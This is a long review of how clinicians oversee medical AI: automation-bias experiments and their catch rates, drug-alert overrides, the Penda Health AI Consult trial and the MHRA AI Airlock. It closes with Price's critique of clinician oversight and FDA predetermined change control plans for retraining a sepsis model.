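A trial in Pakistan tested whether doctors with AI training would resist errors planted in AI recommendations. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) give the protocol in *Trust or Verify?*, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according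 to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians received sound recommendations for all six cases, while the researchers inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations given to the other half.

Physicians given the faulty recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% in the other group. Their leading diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5%. Only half of the advice they received was faulty. If they did as well as the other group on the three cases with sound advice, they were right in about 62% of the cases with faulty advice, and some of those correct diagnoses probably came from physicians who never opened the advice.

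No group in this trial worked without ChatGPT. The gap therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of good advice, and the trial can't separate the two.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, measured clinicians alone. They gave 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortage of breath that can have several causes at once. For each patient, the clinician decided whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. The AI scored each condition from 0 to 100.

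When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its predictions made the right treatment decision 50% of the time, compared with 62% when they made such decisions alone. Each decision was a yes or a no, so being right meant going against the AI, and the catch rate was therefore about 50%. Every clinician did the unaided cases first, so tiredness might account for part of the drop of about 12 percentage points.

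### Draft messages, tissue slides and mammograms

Researchers can control what the clinician sees by planting errors, but real errors may be rarer than planted ones. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which the same readers assessed lung tissue with and without the PulmoFoundation model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Readers were less accurate with the AI in 32 readings, and the paper attributes 12 of these to readers adopting a wrong output.

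Twelve cases are only a tenth of the 120, but readers did not necessarily catch the wrong advice in the other 108. A reader may have misdiagnosed the tissue both with and without the AI, in which case the patient receives the wrong diagnosis either way.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) also defines automation bias strictly, counting only errors that were unlikely to occur without the AI's input. In its experiment with tissue images, the frequency of such errors was about 7%. Time pressure did not make them more frequent, but people followed the AI's wrong values more closely when they had less time. The experiment had few cases, so it is weak evidence that time pressure does not affect their frequency. It gives some support to treating enough time as one of the conditions for meaningful oversight.

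Catch rates were lower when doctors edited text that AI had drafted. Biro and colleagues (2025) gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox of 18 patient messages with draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*). Between 13 and 15 of the doctors failed to correct the errors adequately, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. If that range applies to each error, the catch rate was between 25% and 35%.

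Editing a drafted reply differs from making a diagnosis in a way that may matter, because a doctor can improve a fluent draft's tone without checking its medical claim. The experiment had no group that wrote replies without drafts, so it can't show how many errors the doctors would have made on their own. It also didn't show whether a patient would have acted on the wrong reply or phoned to question it.

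The best-known older experiment produced a much larger effect. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes this 2023 experiment, in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. The supposed AI's suggestions were all right for the first ten mammograms, to build confidence in it, and deliberately wrong for 12 of the next 40. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

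Experience helped, but even the most experienced group missed more than half of the wrong suggestions. Like the Pakistani trial, this study compared accuracy after right advice with accuracy after wrong advice. This may exaggerate the harm, because right advice can raise accuracy above the unaided level. Jabbour and colleagues later compared wrong advice with no advice and found a drop of 12 points, rather than 37 to 60, although they tested a different task.

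Much of this may not be specific to machines either. In an earlier experiment, Gaube and colleagues used only advice written by humans but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Bad advice reduced accuracy whatever the label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). Reviewers would therefore not necessarily be more critical of advice from a senior colleague than of advice from software.

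Four of the experiments allow at least a rough catch rate on the same definition:

| Experiment | Share of advice that was wrong | Catch rate | Same measure for people who did not see the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 51 of 140 consultations, not planted | At most 43% | At most 60% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | At least one prediction in half of the AI-assisted cases, by design | About 50% | 62% |
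| Biro and colleagues | 4 of 18 drafts, planted | 25% to 35% | Not measured |
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 mammograms, planted | 20% to 46%, rising with experience | Not measured |

The 40% in the worked example lies within this range. Of 500 wrong outputs, 400 would reach patients at a catch rate of 20%, and 250 at a rate of 50%.

The rates could be higher or lower on a real ward. Participants in these four experiments saw wrong advice far more often than they would with a model that errs in 2% of cases, and frequent errors may make people suspicious. (Sepsis alerts are different, because three in four are false in the running example.) Participants also knew that researchers would assess their answers, which probably made them more careful than a doctor at the end of a night shift. But they had no patient in front of them, and a doctor who can examine the patient, repeat a test or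 ask a colleague has more ways to discover that the advice is wrong. Only studies of daily practice can show which of these influences is strongest.

### Correct advice that doctors leave unused

A hospital that worries only about automation bias could make its doctors too ready to reject an assistant's advice. In the Madrid experiment, the assistant was right in 89 of the 140 consultations where doctors could see its suggestions. In 16 of those 89 (18%), the doctor's first diagnosis did not match the correct suggestion. The doctor may have listed it second or third in some of the 16, so 18% is not exactly an overrule rate, but it is far above the 2.1% that would be tolerable in the worked example.

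The trial in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) was the first to draw wide attention to clinicians not using AI advice. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% and those with only conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it.

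The physicians with GPT-4 therefore missed most of the improvement it could have offered. They may have rejected good answers, asked poor questions or hardly used it, and we can't tell which from the scores alone. Later results are more favourable. The family doctors in Madrid did better with an assistant that displayed its suggestions without being asked.

Specialists may be particularly reluctant to rely on AI advice. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied more on correct than on incorrect AI advice, but relied little on AI overall. Relying so little on AI would protect patients from a poor model, but they would also miss much of the benefit of a good one.

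The way a system presents its work can affect trust in wrong outputs and distrust of correct ones differently. *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) compared a language model that used tools and showed how it did so with a version that did not. Across 315 cases, physicians trusted a wrong output 49 times with the tool-using version and 67 times with the other. They distrusted a correct output 5 times with the tool-using version and 37 times with the other. However, the physicians ranked how far they would rely on an output and did not make treatment decisions, and the two versions probably also differed in accuracy.

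### Which remedies helped

#### Explanations

An explanation should help clinicians catch wrong advice if it exposes the model's mistake. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports a 2023 randomised experiment in which Jabbour and colleagues gave clinicians written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. The clinicians' accuracy fell, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. The review also cites work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians agree more with its diagnoses, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

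Studies disagree on whether a language model's written reasoning helps physicians catch its errors. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, less experienced physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases better with a model's suggestions. Biased suggestions took away much of that improvement, and adding the model's step-by-step reasoning did not restore it. But *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a radiology experiment with written cases, found that explaining the reasoning helped physicians identify and correct the model's errors.

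The form of the explanation may account for some of this disagreement. A highlighted patch on an X-ray shows which area influenced the model's output, while a written argument may include a claim that the doctor can check against the chart. Fluent reasoning can still persuade a doctor to accept a wrong answer, so a hospital should test an explanation on wrong outputs before counting it as a safeguard. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* suggests that radiology software could use visual explanations and confidence measures to meet Article 14, but visual explanations did not remove the problem in the 2023 experiment.

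#### Training and warnings

The physicians in the Pakistan trial had all taken a 20-hour course and still did worse with faulty advice. This shows that such training is not sufficient, but it may still help. The trial included no untrained physicians, who might have done even worse.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* compared people who were warned with people who were not. Participants classified simulated samples of dark and light cells, and the AI gave wrong recommendations on one kind of sample. While the AI was giving advice, the warning barely helped on those samples. People who were warned made errors 32% of the time and people who were not 35%, compared with only 4% for people without AI.

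The warning made more difference in the second phase, when people no longer had the AI's help. People who had received the warning were wrong on 15% of the same kind of samples, compared with 24% of those who had not and 6% of people who had never used the AI. People had apparently learned the faulty system's mistake by working with it. If clinicians learn in the same way, withdrawing a bad version would not immediately undo its effects. However, the task was much simpler than diagnosis and needed no medical knowledge.

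#### A signal about each piece of advice

A doctor can't tell from a general warning which output to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial of a more specific signal. Seventy-two physicians with AI training assessed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings by three language models from different families.

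Physicians with these signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the clearest success among the remedies here, but it depends on the other models detecting the error. Errors that researchers plant may be easy for another model to detect. When an error is real, models trained on similar data could make the same one and give it a green light, which would make the doctor less likely to catch it. The trial also tested the traffic light and the benchmark figure together, so it can't show whether the benchmark figure added any benefit.

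#### Deciding before seeing the advice

A clinician who writes down her own diagnosis first can compare it with the AI's answer. A 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium*, tested AI both as a first opinion and as a second opinion after the clinician's own. Both arrangements improved diagnostic performance compared with conventional resources, but clinicians working with the AI did not necessarily do better than the AI alone.

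Clinicians in that trial still benefited from the AI, so it is reasonable to have them decide first. The trial does not show that deciding first helps them catch more wrong advice, because it compared overall performance and did not test how they responded to deliberately wrong advice. Deciding first also does little for a doctor who would make the same mistake as the software, as happened in 19 of the 47 Madrid consultations where the doctor could not see the wrong suggestion.

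#### Withholding doubtful predictions

The most direct remedy is not to show wrong advice. Jabbour and colleagues tested this with 134 of the clinicians in their study. In place of each wrong prediction, these clinicians saw a message that the model was deferring to them. To make the test more realistic, the researchers also withheld some correct predictions, which made up about 11% of those withheld.

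Accuracy partly recovered, but clinicians left a condition untreated more often than they had without AI, especially if they had not used AI in their practice before. Perhaps they took a withheld prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, although each had ticked a box confirming that it could be positive or negative. Undertreatment may be worse than overtreatment in acute respiratory failure, so a hospital could make fewer errors overall and still harm more patients.

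The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide. A real system would have to estimate which of its predictions were wrong. It would show some wrong predictions and hide more right ones than the experiment did, so its results could be worse.

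## What clinicians do with AI advice in daily practice

Hospital software logs each alert and what the clinician did next, so records of daily practice cover far more decisions than the experiments do. But the logs rarely show whether a doctor was right to dismiss an alert.

### Clinicians dismiss most drug alerts

Much of the field evidence comes from an older kind of decision support, which warns prescribers that two drugs may interact. These warnings are usually based on a database of known interactions rather than a trained model. The systematic review *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimates that clinicians override 79.8% of them (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%. The review is still a preprint and has not been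 peer reviewed.

The usual explanation for overridden alerts is alert fatigue. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how, after enough false alarms, clinicians dismiss alerts by habit and overlook the few that could prevent harm. Consistent with this, *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* found that nurses in UK hospitals who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. But part of the study relied on nurses' own reports from a single point in time, so the busiest wards may simply have had both more alerts and more tired nurses.

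Clinicians are also right to override many alerts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that asks doctors to verify a new inpatient's home medications, which can appear before the pharmacists have finished their part of the job. A similar alert fires by accident when an outpatient doctor opens the patient's record.

Studies differ widely on how many overrides are inappropriate. In those that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the figure ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. If these are percentages of all overrides, 798 overrides per 1,000 alerts could include 26 inappropriate ones or more than 700. Some of that spread probably comes from how each team defined "inappropriate". The reasons that clinicians enter don't help much in judging an override, since one of the most common is "Will monitor". Only five of the 44 studies looked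 at what happened to patients, and *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* calls the effect on patient outcomes unproven.

The override rate mixes the quality of the alerts with the judgment of the people who answer them:

override rate = share of false alerts × how often clinicians dismiss them + share of true alerts × how often clinicians dismiss them

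Two hospitals can have the same override rate, the share of alerts that doctors dismiss, even if doctors at one dismiss far more true alerts. Suppose a quarter of the sepsis alerts at both hospitals are true. Doctors at hospital A dismiss 90% of the false alerts and 10% of the true ones, so their override rate is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Doctors at hospital B dismiss 70% of alerts at random, so their rate is also 70%. But out of 1,000 alerts at each hospital, doctors at A wrongly dismiss 25 and doctors at B wrongly dismiss 175.

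Retraining makes the override rate even harder to interpret. If version 2 of the model raises the share of true alerts to 40%, the override rate at A drops to 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58. A committee that watched only this number might think that doctors had become more trusting, even though their judgment had not changed.

Override rates can vary with a patient's medication history. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes slow the breakdown of certain anti-inflammatory painkillers, or NSAIDs. Clinicians overrode 37% of the alerts, with rates ranging from 4% in emergency care to 57% in rheumatology. They overrode 60% of alerts for patients with an earlier NSAID on record, compared with 4% for patients without one (37 of 949, calculated by subtraction).

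A rheumatologist who has watched a patient tolerate a drug for years may have a good reason to continue it, or she may be renewing the prescription out of habit. The override counts don't show which. Clinicians overrode the alert less often for patients with the slowest drug breakdown (30%) than for those with moderately slow breakdown (39%), which suggests they paid some attention to the risk. The yearly override rate stayed between 34% and 40% from 2020 to 2024, so there was no sign of growing fatigue with this alert.

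### Sepsis patients who never set off an alert

An override rate excludes patients for whom no alert appeared. *Who is accountable when clinical AI gets it wrong?* (2026), a blog post by the consultancy Cognizant, reports that the original Epic Sepsis Model missed 67% of patients with sepsis in one external validation. The FDA had not cleared the model, and only the hospitals that used it oversaw it.

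Suppose 100 patients have sepsis and doctors act on 90% of true alerts. If the model detects 33 of the patients, alerts lead to treatment for about 30. Perfect doctors would raise that to 33. A model that detected 60, as the second version did at the thresholds in its validation, would raise it to 54 with doctors no better than before. (Doctors will recognise some of the other patients without the software, and a lower threshold also produces more false alerts, so the real difference would be smaller.)

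Busy clinicians are badly placed to notice when alerts stop coming, because they have no reason to look for a prompt that never appeared. At the University of Pennsylvania's health system, an algorithm predicts cancer patients' risk of death and prompts oncologists to discuss treatment and end-of-life wishes with them. During the pandemic, it became seven percentage points worse at predicting who would die. The oncologist who led a study of the algorithm told KFF Health News that it failed hundreds of times to prompt a discussion (*Health care AI, intended to save money*). A routine technical check revealed the decline.

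Evidence on whether clinical AI tools help patients in real use is patchy. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* found that only eight of 20 studies had tested their tool live or prospectively, and most took place at single centres. Some multi-site evaluations found lower accuracy than on stored data but still fewer deaths among high-risk patients, so a tool can be worth using even if it falls short of its benchmark accuracy.

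### An AI safety check in Nairobi clinics

At Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, software reviews the clinician's work, reversing the usual arrangement. Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and one supervised year, provide most of the care. The tool, AI Consult, sends the clinician's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o each time the clinician moves on from an important field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red pop-up warning but can then change the plan or keep it.

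*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 20,589 visits to clinicians who had the tool with 18,990 visits to clinicians who did not. Penda had randomly assigned the clinicians to the two groups within each of 15 clinics. For clinicians without access, the software ran in the background without displaying anything, so the team could count the warnings those clinicians would have received.

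Independent physicians who did not know about the tool rated a random sample of visits. During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, so raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where the clinician had the tool.

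Penda also tracked the share of visits that ended with a red warning unresolved. At first it was 35% to 40%, both for clinicians who could see the warnings and for those who couldn't. Slow responses from the software were part of the cause. Penda made the software faster, appointed respected colleagues as coaches and told each clinician how their rate compared with everyone else's. The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13% afterwards.

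Physician reviewers found a diagnostic error in 46% of visits that ended with a red (unresolved) diagnosis warning, compared with 21% of those that ended green. Still, more than half of the visits with an unresolved diagnosis warning had no diagnostic error in the reviewers' view. For tests, the error rates were similar (29% for red, 31% for green). By the end of the study, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left no red warnings unresolved, but some of them may have followed warnings they had good reason to reject. Ranking clinicians by how many red warnings they leave unresolved therefore rewards compliance as well as good judgment.

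Several things make the result less certain than the size of the study suggests:

- The raters judged written notes and never saw the patients. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so better record-keeping may explain part of the improvement. Errors in history-taking fell most, by 32%.
- When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only modestly more often than chance.
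- Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better. The difference may be chance, and about 60% of patients gave no answer.
- OpenAI paid for the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis and the writing.

Staff filed 12 patient safety reports, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Penda's review found no case where the tool's advice caused harm, and three in the AI group where following it would probably have prevented or reduced harm. In one of these, an infant with low oxygen died after the tool had recommended giving oxygen. This happened early on, when red alerts did not appear reliably, and it is unclear whether the clinician saw them.

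The team did not count how often clinicians followed a wrong warning, so the study does not show how often they caught one. The clinicians' survey answers suggest that some wrong warnings were followed. One clinician wrote, "It improves quality but also can mislead."

### A note-writing tool that is nearly always right

Clinicians may learn to dismiss alarms that are mostly false and to stop checking a tool that is nearly always right. The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) encountered this concern in its AI Airlock, a programme in which it works with manufacturers to try out existing rules on new AI devices. Its *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that human oversight can change over a device's life and that treating it as a fixed safety control may be inadequate.

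Workshop delegates noted that users may scrutinise outputs less as a product proves reliable. This is plausible, but the closest available figure can't confirm it because it measures the software rather than its users. TORTUS, which turns spoken consultations into clinical notes, reached a precision of 0.989 in real use, so about 11 in 1,000 of its outputs were wrong. The experiments on wrong advice can't confirm the prediction either, because most gave clinicians an hour or so with the AI rather than months.

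If the delegates are right, the effect could be large. Suppose a doctor signs 20 notes a day with 20 statements in each, and 1.1% of the statements are wrong. She sees about four wrong statements a day. If she catches 90% of them, about two stay in the records over a five-day week. If familiarity reduces her catch rate to 30%, about 15 do, even though the software's accuracy hasn't changed.

Precision also doesn't measure what the tool leaves out or whether it goes beyond its intended purpose. TORTUS produced output outside its intended purpose in about 39% of real notes without active guardrails and in 20% with them. A doctor who compares a note with what the patient said may confirm every word without asking whether a transcription tool should have suggested a diagnosis.

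Members of the MHRA's expert committee disagreed about how accurate such a tool must be. Some wanted fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted they could not guarantee that their own transcription was more than 99% accurate. One proposal combined the frequency of errors with their severity, which seems right, since a misspelt street name and a wrong dose would otherwise count the same. Workshop participants also considered review time and edit depth as indirect signs of how carefully people check the tool's output.

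### Skills when the AI is off

Long use of AI may also change how well clinicians work without it, which matters when a hospital has to switch the software off. Colonoscopy is well suited to studying this because the same doctor can examine some patients with AI marking suspicious growths on the video and others without it. A 2025 study measured detection rates in colonoscopies done without AI, after a period of routine AI use.

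A lower rate than before the AI arrived could reflect a loss of skill (deskilling) or a change in the patients, for instance if doctors began to reserve the AI for those most likely to have growths. A comparison group of doctors who worked without AI throughout would help to separate the two explanations. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a 2026 review of reviews, lists deskilling and over-reliance among the harms that researchers still need to learn how to measure.

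At Penda the change seemed to go the other way. The share of visits in which the first check produced a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with AI Consult, and stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. Korom and colleagues conclude that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes before the tool pointed them out. They may have, but GPT-4o assigned the warnings, and clinicians may partly have learned what to write in a note to avoid a red one. The study did not test them with the tool switched off.

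### Who keeps watching after launch

Nobody will notice a slow decline in clinicians' checking of AI advice, or in their skill, unless somebody keeps measuring it. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. None of the studies reported a formal mechanism for ongoing clinician oversight after launch, although nearly all of the projects had involved doctors during development and testing.

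Yesil's short article doesn't name the review or its authors, so readers can't check what counted as a formal mechanism. Its claim that monitoring after launch "was entirely absent" also goes further than its own figure of zero, because a paper about a model's accuracy may have no reason to mention a hospital's safety committee, even if one exists. The figure is weak evidence about what hospitals do, but it is a reason to investigate.

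In a national US survey, 58.1% of hospitals monitored their AI after implementation in 2024, but most of those had no continuous check for drift, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Even a hospital that tracks its model's accuracy every month might not ask nurses what they do with the model's alerts.

### Price's case against relying on individual clinicians

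W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks the whole arrangement asks too much of clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* summarises his argument, which has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Medical AI has flaws that somebody must catch. One algorithm detected pneumonia on X-rays well at the hospital that developed it and failed at others, because it had learned features of the building and equipment rather than of the disease. Fewer than 5% of the AI systems that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020 disclosed the racial make-up of their data.
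2. Current governance leaves much of this work to the clinician. FDA guidance emphasises that clinicians should be able to review the basis for each recommendation and apply their own judgment. Hospitals are supposed to test software locally, but small or poor ones lack the staff and fall back on their clinicians.
3. Most clinicians can't do the work. Many know little about how AI fails, automation bias affects their judgment under pressure, and rushed clinics leave no time for careful review.
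4. Policymakers should therefore make medical AI safe without depending on individual clinicians.

The argument depends mostly on its third premise, which combines evaluating a model with checking its advice about one patient. The Penn algorithm supports Price on evaluating models. But a doctor who knows nothing about training data may still notice that her patient lacks the symptoms in the AI's summary. The catch rates in the experiments, roughly 20% to 50%, show that clinicians catch some errors in AI advice, but not reliably.

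The conclusion also requires the premise that institutions would do better. Price's long-term proposal depends on this premise, but his short-term proposals mostly don't. In the short term, while clinicians remain in the loop, he wants regulators and hospitals to give them a clear and limited role, with training and continuing support. In the long term, he wants regulators to evaluate AI as an independent tool that can work where medical expertise is scarce, developers to test it with minimal clinician oversight, and experts to audit random samples of its output. He argues that this could also bring care to places with few specialists.

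Other papers agree with Price about the problem but don't go as far. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a broad review, shares his doubts about nominal human review but would require stronger checks before diagnosis and treatment and reserve later audits for administrative tasks. *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, an expert consensus, still treats the physician as the frontline monitor of how a tool behaves over time, a role close to the one Price thinks most clinicians can't fill.

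### Replies to Price

Clinicians know context that the software lacks or misreads. At Penda, one clinician complained that AI Consult gave red warnings for injections even after the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting everything and couldn't keep medicine down. If nobody had been entitled to refuse the advice, the system would have pushed those patients towards tablets. The NSAID overrides may also reflect what clinicians knew about patients who had taken the drugs before. But some overrides of drug alerts are mistakes, and in some studies most of them are. Clinicians' knowledge of context is therefore a good reason to let them refuse advice, but it doesn't show that their refusals make a system safe.

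Hospitals can also redesign the review. Penda halved its unresolved warnings while clinicians kept every final decision. An earlier version of AI Consult, which clinicians had to request, reached only about 60% of visits, and clinicians often ignored correct feedback. There is less evidence from elsewhere. *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* reviewed several alternatives to the standard pop-up, and only tailoring alerts to the separate roles of pharmacists and prescribers appeared to raise acceptance. Researchers have tried ranking alerts by severity, requiring a reason for an override and suppressing alerts that a prescriber habitually ignores, but only at single sites. Suppression is risky because the prescriber would no longer see the alert even when it was right.

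Redesign also takes time, which Price says clinicians lack. The median visit lasted 16.4 minutes with AI Consult and 13.0 without it. Across all of Penda's 400,000 yearly visits, the same difference would add up to nearly 23,000 hours of clinicians' work. Newton (2026), in a study of alert fatigue in hospitals, suggests changing organisational practices as well as the software. Providing enough staff would presumably be one such change.

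The most direct objection to Price's long-term proposal is that institutional checks miss errors in individual cases. In the earlier worked example, clinicians caught 200 of a model's 500 errors in 10,000 cases. Experts who audit a random 1% of those cases would find about five errors, perhaps weeks after the patients went home. Price could rightly answer that audits are meant to protect later patients by getting the model fixed or withdrawn, but they don't help the patients whose cases revealed the problem.

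Institutions also lack the capacity that Price would rely on. TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* reports that, of 1,357 AI devices the FDA had cleared by December 2025, researchers found only three that had been evaluated for outcomes such as death or readmission. Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, said he did not believe any US health system could validate an AI algorithm in its own clinical care, according to KFF Health News. Price wants regulators and medical organisations to build better checks, so this shortage is an objection to removing the clinician before those checks exist.

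The dispute is partly empirical, and the answer may differ by task. A hospital could compare the software's advice with clinicians' final decisions on the same patients, and count the errors that clinicians corrected and those they introduced. If clinicians introduce more errors than they correct, Price is right about that task, and the time they spend on review would do more good elsewhere.

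## What regulators let a manufacturer change without a new review

Price wants regulators to take over much of the checking that now falls to clinicians. If a manufacturer retrains its model every year, a regulator can either review every version or agree in advance which changes the manufacturer may make without review. The FDA can agree in advance by authorising a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) together with the device. The plan lists changes the manufacturer may make without a new submission.

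Without a plan, a US manufacturer generally needs a new submission before any change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness, and retraining can easily do that. The manufacturer only has to record minor changes in its own files, so they don't belong in a plan.

Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) explains what a plan for an AI device should contain. The current version, issued in August 2025, recommends the same three parts, but manufacturers should check finer points of the 2024 text against it before relying on them. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from its authorised plan may break the law.

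All of this applies only to devices that the FDA authorises, so no such plan limited how Epic could change its original sepsis model, which the FDA had not cleared.

### The three parts of a plan

Suppose the manufacturer of the shared sepsis model wants to retrain it every year at hospitals A, B and C.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. The FDA recommends including only a few specific changes that the manufacturer can test. The description should also cover how often updates are expected, whether software or people will carry them out, and whether every hospital will get the same one. For the sepsis model, the manufacturer might plan to retrain the coefficients each January on the previous year's adult patients, keep the same inputs, and have staff install one version at all three hospitals. "Improve the model as data become available" would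 be too vague, because nobody could tell which test such a change had to pass.

The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will make, test and release each change. It has four components:

- Data management: how the manufacturer will collect new records, decide which patients truly had sepsis, and keep test data away from training.
- Retraining: what triggers it, such as a date, a quantity of new data or observed drift, and which parts of the model may change.
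- Performance evaluation: the measures, the statistical tests and the minimum results, all fixed beforehand.
- Update procedures: how the new version will reach hospitals, what users will learn about it, and how the manufacturer will monitor it afterwards.

The FDA advises that test data should generally come from several sites that supplied no training data. This is awkward for federated learning because hospitals A, B and C all train the model, so the manufacturer would need records from other hospitals. Those records would show whether the model works elsewhere, but not whether it still works at C, so it would be sensible to test on records from C too.

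The manufacturer should also compare each new version with both the previous version and the original, which the FDA reviewed. Suppose the protocol allows a loss of up to two percentage points in the share of septic patients detected, and each version detects 1.5 points fewer than the one before. If the manufacturer compared each version only with the previous one, versions 2, 3 and 4 would all pass, although version 4 would be 4.5 points worse than the original. Version 3 would fail a comparison with the original because it is three points worse.

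The impact assessment describes the benefits and risks of each change, how the planned tests address those risks, and how the changes affect one another. Suppose the plan covers both yearly retraining and the new lactate analyser at C. If the analyser reads slightly high, it raises risk scores at C. Retraining might then reduce the weight of lactate to compensate, which would lower scores at A and B, where nothing was wrong. Each change could look harmless alone, so the FDA also asks manufacturers to assess their cumulative effect.

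### One retraining of the sepsis model

Suppose the plan requires that each version detect at least 60% of septic patients and that at least 25% of its alerts be correct. If version 2 detects 63% and 26% of its alerts are correct, the manufacturer can document the results and release it without another FDA review.

A harder case is a version that improves on one measure but narrowly fails on the other. On test data with 100 septic patients, version 1 detects 60 and raises 240 alerts, of which 25% are true. A retrained version detects 70 and raises 286 alerts, of which 24.5% are true. Many doctors would accept 36 more false alerts to find 10 more septic patients, but the retrained version falls below the 25% minimum for true alerts.

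The plan should state that the manufacturer will record a failed test and not release the version that failed. The manufacturer may repeat the test only if it finds that the cause lay outside the plan, which might include a corrupted test file. If it released the failed version anyway, the device would generally be adulterated and misbranded under US law, and the FDA could seize it or seek an injunction. The manufacturer could still ask the FDA for an ordinary review of that version.

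This strictness will sometimes delay a better model. But a manufacturer that could relax its limits after seeing the results would probably find a reason to release almost any model, and the FDA's advance authorisation would do little to restrict what it released.

The same reasoning settles most other changes to the sepsis model:

| Proposed change | Can the manufacturer make it under the plan? |
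|---|---|
| Retrain on newer adult patients and pass every test | Yes |
| Accept results from the new lactate analyser at C | Only if the plan lists this change and the tests for it |
| Use a different alert threshold at C | Only if the plan describes local changes and the reasons for them |
| Extend an adult model to the children's ward | Almost certainly not, because the device would serve a new group of patients |
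| Let the software order lactate tests | Almost certainly not, because its intended use would change |
| Lower the 25% minimum | Generally not, because changing the plan normally needs a new submission |

A plan can include changes that improve performance for a particular patient group if the original authorisation already included that group. For example, the manufacturer could plan to retrain the model for dialysis patients once it had more of their records.

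### What users must be told

The FDA recommends that manufacturers tell users about known problems that an update addresses, such as false alarms for dialysis patients, and about any differences in performance or inputs.

The labelling, which includes the instructions for use, should state that the device uses machine learning and has an authorised plan. After an update, it should describe the change, the data behind it and the device's current performance. It should explain how users will learn of changes, for example through a version history. It should not describe planned changes as if the version in use already included them.

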